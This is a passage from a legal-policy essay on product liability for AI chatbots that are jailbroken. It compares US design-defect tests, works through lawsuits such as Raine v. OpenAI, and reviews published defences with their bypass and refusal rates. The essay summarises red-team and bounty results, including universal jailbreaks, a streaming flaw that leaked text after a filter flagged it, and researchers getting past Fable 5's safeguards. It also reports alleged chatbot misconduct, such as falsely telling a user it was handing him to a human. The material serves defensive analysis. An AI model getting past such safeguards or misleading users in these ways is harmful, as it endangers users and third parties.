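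Critics had complained about the rule since its first draft. Toke describes how opposition, mainly from lawyers for injured people, derailed a vote planned for 1994, and how one law professor told the Institute that the draft was "itself demonstrably defective". The Institute adopted the same standard a year later. Toke thought it did reflect the law in most states. Purvis (2014), in *Alternative approaches to alternative design*, recalls that some opponents later accused the Institute of serving special interests. Keating makes the more measured and persuasive criticism that courts were and remain sharply divided, and that the Restatement took one side while presenting its choice as a summary of the law.

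The count calls for some caution, partly because its authors were defending their own rule. Lawyers who have evidence of a safer design will also use it whether or not the law requires them to, so a run of successful cases with such evidence is little evidence of what would happen without it. The article's footnotes also include an exception, Liggett Group v. Davis (2007), in which a Florida appeal court found that a smoker had offered no reasonable alternative to the cigarettes but upheld the verdict on consumer expectations.

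Several states have since changed their tests. Wisconsin's legislature adopted the alternative design requirement in 2011. But in Tincher v. Omega Flex (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let claimants use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-utility test. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the requirement in Aubin v. Union Carbide (2015). The Florida change matters for chatbots because the Character.AI and Florida State University cases both arose there.

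### The running example in different states

Suppose the developer in the running example had no output filter, although a suitable one was available at modest cost. The victim can point to that filter and has a good chance of reaching a jury in Texas, Connecticut or California, because the differences between the tests hardly matter when the evidence is this strong.

The differences between these tests matter much more if the developer had every safeguard then in use and the user found a jailbreak that nobody had seen before. In Texas, or under section 2(b), the claim probably fails before trial because the victim has no better design to offer. In Connecticut the claim could in principle proceed, but the victim would have trouble telling jurors what the developer should have done. In California the victim can make the developer justify its design, and jurors can consider what researchers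 have learned since. The developer may well succeed, given how useful the assistant is to everyone else, but it would have to persuade a jury, and many companies would rather settle.

The burden of proof can also decide a close case. If the experts disagree about whether a stricter filter would have been worth the extra refusals, and the jurors find both sides equally convincing, the victim loses in Texas but wins in California, where the developer has the burden.

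### Do users expect safeguards to resist jailbreaks?

Under the consumer expectations test, a victim could win without comparing designs if ordinary users expect anything definite of safeguards. They probably expect an assistant to refuse a plain request for help with a violent crime. If the assistant helped the first time it was asked, a lawyer could compare its safeguards to the air bag in McCabe, a safety device that did nothing in the situation it was meant for.

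Users' expectations after a refusal are much less clear. Most users have never tried to jailbreak anything, and they can't learn from ordinary use how many attempts a safeguard should withstand. Under Soule, an expert can't tell the jury what ordinary users expect. Harcourt also looks like a bad precedent for the victim, since a jailbreak likewise involves an unusual series of steps and safety systems that few users understand. A California judge would probably have the running example decided under the risk-benefit test, though a case in which the user only rephrased the question once could go either way.

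Advertising might make consumers' expectations more definite. In Castro v. QVC Network, a shopping channel had promoted a roasting pan for cooking a 25-pound turkey, and a buyer burned herself lifting out a turkey of that size. The pan may have been reasonably safe for lighter food, but a federal appeals court applying New York law held that she was entitled to a separate jury instruction on consumer expectations. A developer that told schools its assistant could not be talked into giving dangerous help could face the same argument.

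The test can also work against the victim. In Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger (2002), a three-year-old boy fatally shot himself with his father's handgun. His mother proposed several designs that would have made the gun harder for a small child to fire, but Maryland's highest court rejected her claim because the gun had worked just as any consumer would expect. A developer could similarly argue that everybody has heard of jailbreaks, so nobody expects an assistant to be immune. In a state that used only this test, that argument might succeed even if an inexpensive filter would have prevented the injury. According to Twerski and Henderson, Maryland courts have since returned to risk-utility for most design claims, which suggests some discomfort with the result.

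### Geistfeld's case for the older rule

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks courts should give consumer expectations a larger role. The Restatement's drafters thought courts were applying negligence under the name of strict liability. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Geistfeld believes the courts meant to impose liability that really was strict, based on ideas from warranty, the law of what sellers promise about their goods. His views may carry some weight because he is the Reporter for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to derive principles for AI from existing tort law.

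In July 2026, Geistfeld applied this history to AI. He criticizes how the Restatement handles malfunctions more than he criticizes section 2(b) itself. The Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This works for an air bag because engineers specify which physical triggers should inflate it. An air bag that follows the specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt.

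Developers tend to define AI safety measures by their results, such as avoiding crashes or filtering harmful content. Any harm the measure fails to prevent is then contrary to the developer's intention, so it counts as a malfunction, however good the design was. The developer is strictly liable for any imperfection, and adding another safeguard only creates another result it can be liable for not achieving. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

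He proposes returning to section 402A, the 1965 rule, which he reads as a kind of warranty against malfunctions that disappoint consumers. A court would decide whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect all risk to be eliminated, so a single failure would not be enough to establish liability. In this respect the older strict rule would be easier on developers than the newer one. This fits with Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which criticizes mainstream tort theory as biased towards making AI businesses pay for injuries without proof of a defect.

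The proposal suits failures in ordinary use quite well. An ordinary user can sensibly judge whether a chatbot should still respond safely to talk of suicide after hundreds of messages, and a warning could at least reach the family.

It suits jailbreaks less well. Geistfeld's account of the developer's intention may not apply to them. If a developer aims only to make jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, as OpenAI does with universal ones, a jailbreak that took a skilled person three weeks to find does not depart from that intention, and there is no perfection tax to remove. The developer can also argue that the user's manipulation was the sole cause (Section 3).

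Warnings pose a larger difficulty. A warning normally lets the person at risk take care or stay away, but the victim in the running example would never have seen one. A notice that safeguards sometimes fail may even encourage a user who wants dangerous help. If the notice still lowered the standard, a developer could limit its liability with a sentence in its terms of service that protects nobody. One could argue that such a warning is inadequate because it cannot reach the person in danger, but the court would then again have to ask what people expect of safeguards without a warning, and for jailbreaks that question may have no answer.

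### The case for keeping risk-utility

For jailbreaks, the risk-utility test seems better. It counts the danger to the victim whether or not the victim or anyone else had expectations about chatbots. It also avoids the perfection tax, because a developer that could not reasonably have done better is not liable. In *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997), co-Reporter James Henderson argues more generally that reasonable consumers can expect only reasonable designs, so a court that tries to make consumer expectations objective will end up weighing designs anyway.

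The main objection is that victims may be unable to prove their case. Geistfeld notes that many scholars think AI systems are too opaque for anyone to establish negligence or a defect in the usual way, and conclude that commercial suppliers should be strictly liable. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song" but concedes that its appeal is understandable.

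Opacity is less of an obstacle in a jailbreak case than in most. A victim who proposes an output filter or a limit on repeated attempts does not have to explain why the model produced a particular answer, because the safeguard works from outside the model and an expert can test it. But the victim lacks the developer's evidence of what its own testers had found, what safeguards it considered installing, and what the logs recorded about this user. A court can address this by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as California does, while still comparing the designs.

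A legislature could also make evidence easier for victims to obtain. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill, binding on no state, from a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It would have courts consider whether a developer's safeguards were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention", including jailbreaking. Developers would have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and if they failed to produce relevant records, a court could assume that those records were unfavorable to them. But the bill would supplement each state's existing law on design defects, not replace it. A victim in Texas would get better access to the developer's records but would still have to prove a safer alternative, unless the legislature also amended section 82.005.

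## What counts as an alternative design for a model

A victim who has to prove a safer alternative must first describe it. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, a plaintiff cannot win under the Restatement's rule simply by criticizing the maker's design. The victim in the running example must therefore do more than say that the assistant was too easy to jailbreak.

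### What the claimant has to specify

New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999) has one blank for the judge to describe the feature the plaintiff thinks the product should have had, and another for the maker's reasons for leaving it out. Jurors then decide whether the safety benefits of that one change would have outweighed its costs and other disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness or safety. The instruction's notes use the law professor David Owen's term for this comparison, "micro-balance".

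An alternative design must be specific enough for an expert to test it and for the developer to show what else it would have blocked. A usable proposal might be that, on the day of the conversation, the service should have checked every answer about a named class of weapon, blocked any that the filter rated more than 50% likely to be harmful, and suspended an account after five blocks until an employee had reviewed it. "Make it safer" is too vague for anyone to work out its drawbacks, and "add an output filter" is only a little better, since a filter can be lenient or strict.

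Raine v. OpenAI illustrates why a safeguard's threshold and its response to a flag both matter. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. A safeguard set to act at 50% would have acted about eight times as often as one set at 90%. But the system scored the last photograph he uploaded at 0%, so no threshold would have caught that image on its own. The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, whatever the score. If so, a more accurate classifier would have made a difference only if OpenAI had also changed the response to a flag.

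Even a well-specified improvement does not prove a defect, because several designs can be reasonably safe. Jurors might prefer the victim's proposed threshold and still find the developer's acceptable. In the article that Mondaq republished, defence lawyers at Arnold & Porter predict that design claims against AI companies will depend on evidence of feasible alternatives, not on general rhetoric about harm.

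### Volokh's list for false statements

The law professor Eugene Volokh made an early attempt to identify alternative designs in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, which concerns chatbots that invent libelous claims about real people. He suggested that a company could check whether a quotation appears in the model's training data before showing it to the user. If that proved infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks, except when the user wanted fiction or a hypothetical. It could also recheck any answer that seemed to accuse somebody of misconduct.

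Volokh based the last suggestion on an experiment. He asked ChatGPT to name American law professors who had been convicted of crimes, and it named one who, it said, had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more about the allegations, it withdrew them. Many users would never ask a follow-up question, so he proposed that the software do the checking itself.

These proposals are specific enough to argue about because each describes what the program would do and when. Their limits also keep the cost down. Volokh accepts that some might fail because they are infeasible or damage useful features. He also notes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation, and he cites a California case, Gonzalez v. Autoliv, in which a maker's failure to consider a risk counted as evidence on whether its design was defective. That argument would rarely work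 for jailbreaks, because developers discuss them at length in their own reports.

The proposals would also need some changes for a jailbreak case, because Volokh's users were not trying to defeat the check. Input that misleads a model the first time may mislead it again when it reviews its own answer. A claimant would do better to propose a separate classifier and specify how much of the conversation it would examine.

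### The alternatives in Raine and Shamblin

Adam Raine's parents say that safer alternatives to GPT-4o, the model he used, were "both feasible and obvious". Their main proposal is that ChatGPT should have firmly refused self-harm requests, as OpenAI's guidelines had required since 2022. They also propose that it should have ended dangerous conversations and referred him to real help, and that OpenAI should have added age checks and parental controls. They point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal.

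The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, propose similar designs. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) lists them as true refusal or termination, robust crisis escalation, and effective guardrails already deployed elsewhere. The parents also allege that ChatGPT told their son it was handing him over to a human but did not connect him to one. Courthouse News reported that Austin Gray's mother, in a related suit over his death, seeks a court order requiring hard-coded refusals, automatic termination, and mandatory reports to a user's emergency contacts.

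The old refusal rule is strong evidence of feasibility because OpenAI itself had used it. The copyright comparison is weaker evidence because recognizing a crisis that develops over months is harder than recognizing a request for copyrighted text. In the Raines' example, ChatGPT declined to provide the full text of a named book, and the purpose of such a request is clear from its wording.

Most of these proposals would need adapting before they could help the victim of a jailbreak.

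| Proposed alternative | Relevance to a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A rule requiring refusal | Little, because the assistant in the running example did refuse and the user got past it |
| Ending the conversation | Some, if the limit follows the account and the user cannot simply open a new chat |
| Safeguards already used for other content | Considerable, if the developer had a stronger filter that it could have applied to this subject |
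| Crisis escalation | Little, because the user is not the person in danger, though staff could review flagged accounts |
| Age checks and parental controls | None, unless the user is a minor |

### Safety for everyone else

A design that would have prevented the victim's injury is not a reasonable alternative if it puts other people in equal or greater danger. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-1 Design Defect* (1999) quotes a Restatement note under which the avoided injury is then "of no moment".

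This could be a problem for the Raines' main proposal. They object to a 2024 rule that required ChatGPT to give people in distress a space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. They say OpenAI adopted it to keep users engaged. But there is also a safety argument for the rule, since a person who confides in a chatbot and gets a flat refusal may have nobody else to turn to. If flat refusals endangered as many people as they protected, the earlier rule requiring them would not be a reasonable alternative, even if it would have saved Adam Raine.

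A better design would stop giving harmful help without abandoning the user. The complaint cites a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and directing the person to someone they trust or a crisis line. Handing the conversation to a trained person might help more. Requiring the chatbot to alert emergency contacts is riskier, because some users would stop confiding in it, and for others the contact may be part of the problem.

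A filter against jailbreaks can also cause injuries. If it blocked every detailed answer about computer attacks, it would also block a technician trying to get an intruder out of a hospital's network. If the people it cut off suffered injuries as numerous and serious as those it prevented, the victim's proposal would fail before anyone considered its price. If their injuries were fewer or milder, jurors would weigh them among the proposal's disadvantages. The victim can narrow the proposal, perhaps with a higher threshold for blocking or exceptions for verified professionals, but each exception makes it less certain that the filter would have stopped the user in this case.

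### The model or the whole service

A proposal also has to identify the product it would change. The Raines define the product as ChatGPT "with the GPT-4o model", though in places they describe the model alone as defective. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

If the product is only the trained model, the victim in the running example has to propose better safety training, because an output filter is a separate piece of software. If the product is the whole service, the victim can propose a change to any layer, but the product's safety is also judged with every layer in place. A model that is easy to jailbreak may have a filter behind it that stops nearly all harmful outputs, and evidence about the model alone would then be a poor measure of the danger to the public.

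For a hosted model, it is better to treat the whole service as the design being compared, because the user reached the whole service and the developer controlled all of it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes recent American cases as examining software feature by feature, which supports this approach. If another company has built its own app on the developer's model, the fairest comparison for each company is with what it could have changed. For an open-weight model, the comparison excludes the developer's own filters.

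### Which version, on which date

In a petition reproduced with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for several families said that their cases involved the same product "and even version". But the Raine complaint suggests that a model's name is not precise enough to identify a design. OpenAI replaced its 2022 guidelines on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. On February 12, 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died in April 2025, so he used one named model under two sets of rules. The complaint is inconsistent about when the refusal rule ended, giving May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another.

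New Jersey's statute gives the maker a defence if no practical alternative existed when the product left its control. For a hosted model, a court might set that time at the launch, the latest relevant update or the conversation itself. The choice hardly matters to the Raines' main proposal, because the refusal rule existed before all three, but it could decide a jailbreak case. Suppose a good filter became available six months after the launch, and the user obtained dangerous help six months after that. The filter would count as an available alternative if the court used the date of the conversation, but not if it used the launch date.

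It would be more sensible to judge the service as it stood on the day of the conversation, and to ask what the developer could reasonably have installed and tested by then, than to use the launch date or treat every update as a new product. If the launch date always governed, a developer could run an old model for years despite well-known jailbreaks and face only negligence claims. If every update created a new product, a trivial correction to the menus would reopen the entire design. The developer produces each answer on computers it controls and can change the filter for every user at once. That puts it in a different position from a carmaker, which has parted with the cars it sold and, as a developer might point out, does not have to rebuild them.

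Developers sometimes offer two versions of a model at the same time. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, but Austin Gray could still use the older model. A claimant who used the older version can propose the newer one as the alternative design, provided it was safer. The developer can reply that people chose the older version for qualities the newer one lacked. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version that would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o.

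### Less capable models and withheld releases

A model without chemistry knowledge cannot be jailbroken into giving dangerous chemistry help, but it may be a different product. Under New Jersey's instruction on weighing risks and benefits, it matters whether a substitute was available that would "meet the same needs or perform the same functions". The state's supreme court drew a useful distinction between essential and merely desirable characteristics in Roberts v. Rich Foods (1995), although it was interpreting a separate defence for dangers inherent in a product. It treated a characteristic as essential if removing it would measurably reduce the product's fitness for its central function.

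Broad competence is central to a general-purpose assistant, so a much weaker model is probably a different product. But a developer could leave out detailed knowledge of how to grow a dangerous pathogen and still offer much the same product, since most people use the assistant for email and homework. Computer security is a harder case because the skill needed to find a flaw is also needed to repair it. In such cases, a claimant might propose restricting access to the model's abilities instead of reducing them. This seems practicable, since Anthropic has paired versions of one model, with stronger safeguards on the one for general use.

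Withholding a model altogether is harder to present as an alternative design. New Jersey's instruction does ask whether a careful maker would have refused to sell the product "at all in the form in which it was sold". The last few words matter, because someone who says that the developer should have waited until its filter was ready is really proposing the model with the filter. To avoid the state's defence for products with no feasible alternative, a claimant needs the judge to find three things by clear and convincing evidence:

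- The product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous.
- Ordinary users cannot be expected to know its risks, or it threatens serious injury to other people.
- It has little or no usefulness.

An injured bystander might well satisfy the second condition, but a general-purpose assistant would fail the last. Such an assistant is also a poor fit for the Restatement's exception for manifestly unreasonable designs.

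Proposing a later launch as the alternative design raises a similar difficulty. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. If true, that may be good evidence of negligence, but it does not identify a safer design unless the family can also say what OpenAI would have changed after more testing.

### The missing line of code

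Developers may object that this exercise does not suit language models. The National Law Review article anticipates the argument that nobody can link a particular output to "pinpointable programming" or explain precisely why the model produced it. That fairly describes a system that learns its behavior in training.

A claimant can compare two opaque AI systems without explaining how either works. An expert can send the same requests to the service with and without the proposed filter, repeating each one because answers vary, and count how often harmful help gets through and how often the filter blocks a legitimate request. The Raine complaint uses similar evidence. Citing OpenAI's report on GPT-5, the family says that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests that ran over several turns. Those scores show a weakness without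 identifying its cause inside the model. To establish a safer design, the family would also need another system's score on the same test.

The objection has more force when the proposed alternative is different safety training. Someone would have to retrain the model and test the result, which could be very expensive and would require parameters that only the developer might have. A claimant could compare the model with a competitor's, but the two would differ in so many ways that it would be hard to attribute any difference in safety to the training. Lawyers in jailbreak cases therefore have a practical reason to propose filters and account limits instead.

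## The defences available and what they cost

A claimant who proposes a filter or an account limit needs evidence that it works and some idea of how much it burdens everyone else. Developers have published a good deal about both, but more for some defences than for others. The best documented defence is Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the most impressive results in the published work come from versions of defences that no company could have sold.

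### Safety training

Safety training doesn't require a second program to check each answer once the model is in use. Besides learning from people's ratings, a model can now learn to reason about written rules. *Deliberative Alignment*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2024, describes one method. A model first answers sample requests with the relevant safety policy in its instructions, writing out its reasoning before each reply. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results. The good ones become training examples with the policy text removed, so the model learns to apply the rules without being given them each time. Further training rewards replies that the grader rates as consistent with the policy.

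OpenAI trains its current reasoning models to think before they answer, and says this helps them follow its policies and resist jailbreaks. The extra reasoning takes time and computing power on harmless requests too, though it also improves the answers.

In 2025, safety training alone did little against determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using prompts from outside testers. A version with no safety training gave harmful help about 16% of the time, and safety training lowered that only to about 14%. An input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter lowered it to 0.5%. The testers had written those prompts to get past filters, often by softening the question, so the results may understate how well safety training works against cruder requests.

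Training has improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Such comparisons can overstate the improvement. The fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card used prompts that automated attackers had designed to beat its past models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize one attacker's style. Astra was also less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, so better training need not increase over-refusal.

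If attempts were independent, a user facing a 91.5% refusal rate would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and most are less skilful than OpenAI's test prompts, but the risk from repeated attempts explains why developers do not rely on training alone.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and what they should block. In the company's example, the filters should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful then writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds. Other software translates and rewords them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses the results, along with other harmless material, to train an input filter and an output filter.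 The output filter works token by token, so users can read an answer while Claude is still writing it.

Sharma and colleagues describe two versions, and a lawyer could easily confuse their results. The first was a prototype that Anthropic tuned for robustness. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would have given.

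One report seemed to succeed until Anthropic found that its service had kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output filter flagged the answer. The filter had worked, but the product around it failed to stop the text, which is a good reason for a claimant to specify what happens after a flag as well as what triggers one.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A developer could hardly be expected to sell a product with that refusal rate, so Anthropic rebuilt the filters with a longer list of permitted topics and a smaller underlying model. For the main tests, the new filters targeted only chemical weapons. They blocked over 95% of 5,681 machine-written jailbreaks that differed from those in their training, while Claude with safety training alone blocked 14%.

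This version inconvenienced users much less. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When Anthropic applied the same improvements to the full range of weapons, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic. However, this version had so far been tested only against automated attacks, and the version that went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak had refused nearly half its users' requests.

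In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online for a week so that people could try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a near-universal one. The conditions favored the attackers. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions.

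### The successor

The first filters checked the question and the answer separately, so they could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that follows the whole exchange. This more than halved the rate of serious failures but used 50% more computing power than the older filters.

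Splitting the screening into two stages reduces the compute it takes. The first stage, which needs little compute, screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. Because the first stage never refuses requests itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In the final version, the first stage is a "probe" that reads the model's internal activity, and it refers about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

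The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Serious failures found | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
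| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found its one serious failure after 30 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. However, one failure is too few to estimate a rate precisely. By the usual statistical margin, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is worse than the older filters' result. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that the program had missed, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

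The new system clearly uses less computing power. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing required when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported in 2025. The drop is smaller against the older design that Cunningham and colleagues ran for comparison, which refused 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate versions refused slightly less often than the final one. The final system refuses about one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

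The refusal figure comes from a "shadow" deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues also say that the system protects that model in regular use. A claimant injured in 2026 can therefore point to a design that a competitor used at very low cost, at least if the model's user sought help with the weapons the system covers. A claimant injured in the spring of 2025 would have had to propose the more expensive first generation.

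### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a harmfulness score. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it. In the final system, the second-stage decision weights the probe's score and the separate classifier's score 55 to 45.

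The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so the two together stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is another reason to let it refer requests but not refuse them.

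Other companies use the same idea, including OpenAI in its checks on Astra. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings informed the use of probes in public versions of Google's Gemini.

Academic detectors are further from commercial use. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks how close a prompt lies to known harmless prompts as it passes through the model's layers. A jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones. On a small open-weight model, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless prompts. On another, it caught 85% even when the attacker knew how it worked. An older detector caught almost none under similar conditions.

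If a detector with that 5% false alarm rate blocked requests on its own, it would refuse one harmless request in 20, about a hundred times the share that Anthropic's whole system refuses. The rate would be tolerable if the detector only referred requests to a second stage, since Anthropic's own probe refers about the same share of traffic. A claimant who proposes such a research method should therefore say where in the service it would be used.

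Only a company with access to the model's activations can install a probe. A business that builds an app on a developer's hosted model generally sees only the text going in and out, so a claimant suing that business would have to propose an ordinary filter.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also screen training text and discard documents that teach something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, had a classifier review them, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining training text. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with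 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That durability is most useful for open-weight models, which the developer's filters cannot protect. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its two open-weight gpt-oss models.

The method has limits as an alternative design. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so an assistant with a search tool might find what was filtered out of its training data. A developer can't apply the method to a finished model and would have to train a new one. The method is also better suited to removing knowledge about biological weapons than about computer attacks, because harmless computer security work requires much of the same knowledge.

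### Monitoring and suspending accounts

People who get past a good filter have usually triggered it many times first. The 339 participants in Anthropic's public demonstration had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. On a commercial service, anyone who repeatedly triggered the filters would stand out. Anthropic said of its demonstration that in ordinary use it could investigate such users and update the classifiers if it found a gap.

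Monitoring may be the most promising defence in the running example, because the user kept trying after a refusal, which gave the developer a signal that did not depend on recognizing the successful attempt. A good filter makes monitoring more effective, since the more attempts a jailbreak takes, the more chances the developer has to notice. Monitoring also makes the filter more effective, since an attacker who must open a new account after every few blocked attempts cannot easily make the thousands of attempts that testers make in a bounty program.

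A developer can respond to a risky account without closing it. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitoring systems use more context. A person whom OpenAI wrongly classes as risky loses some help with computer security but keeps the rest of the assistant. OpenAI's announcement does not report how much misuse this prevents or how many people it affects by mistake, so account monitoring is harder to present to a jury than a filter with a published refusal rate.

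Monitoring needs little computing power compared with running the model, but the developer must keep records of conversations and pay people to review them. Mistaken blocks also affect some users more than others. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 assorted messages should expect at most one block. A toxicologist might get five in a morning, and a rule that suspended accounts after five blocks would lock her out.

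### Vetted access and weaker substitutes

One solution is vetted access, in which a developer gives fuller abilities to people whose work it has checked, such as toxicologists, and applies stricter safeguards to everyone else. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity and Claude Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded version, to the public. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, with access for other defenders to follow through a program called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals versions of Claude with looser biology safeguards.

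When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request from someone without special access, the service can pass it to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early figures from Anthropic showing that more than 95% of sessions never needed this fallback. The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. A claimant can also argue that the developer could have sent doubtful requests to a less capable model, which is a more modest proposal than blocking them.

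Safeguards can still make a model much less useful to particular professions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly helping people with questions about health or coursework. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

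Vetted access also requires a reliable way to tell users apart. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic restored public access on July 1. A claimant could cite the episode to show that a developer can close a known gap within weeks, but would have to accept the extra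 refusals as part of the proposed design.

### Which harms the deployed safeguards cover

The running example leaves open what kind of dangerous help the user wanted. That detail largely determines which deployed safeguards the claimant can cite, because developers have put their strongest filters on a few subjects.

For Anthropic, those subjects are mainly biology and cybersecurity, the two examples in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds chemistry and two subjects that have more to do with protecting and controlling AI technology: copying a model's abilities by training on its answers, and building cutting-edge AI. The cybersecurity restrictions on the later Fable 5.1 are much the same, except that Anthropic allows it to do some vulnerability discovery.

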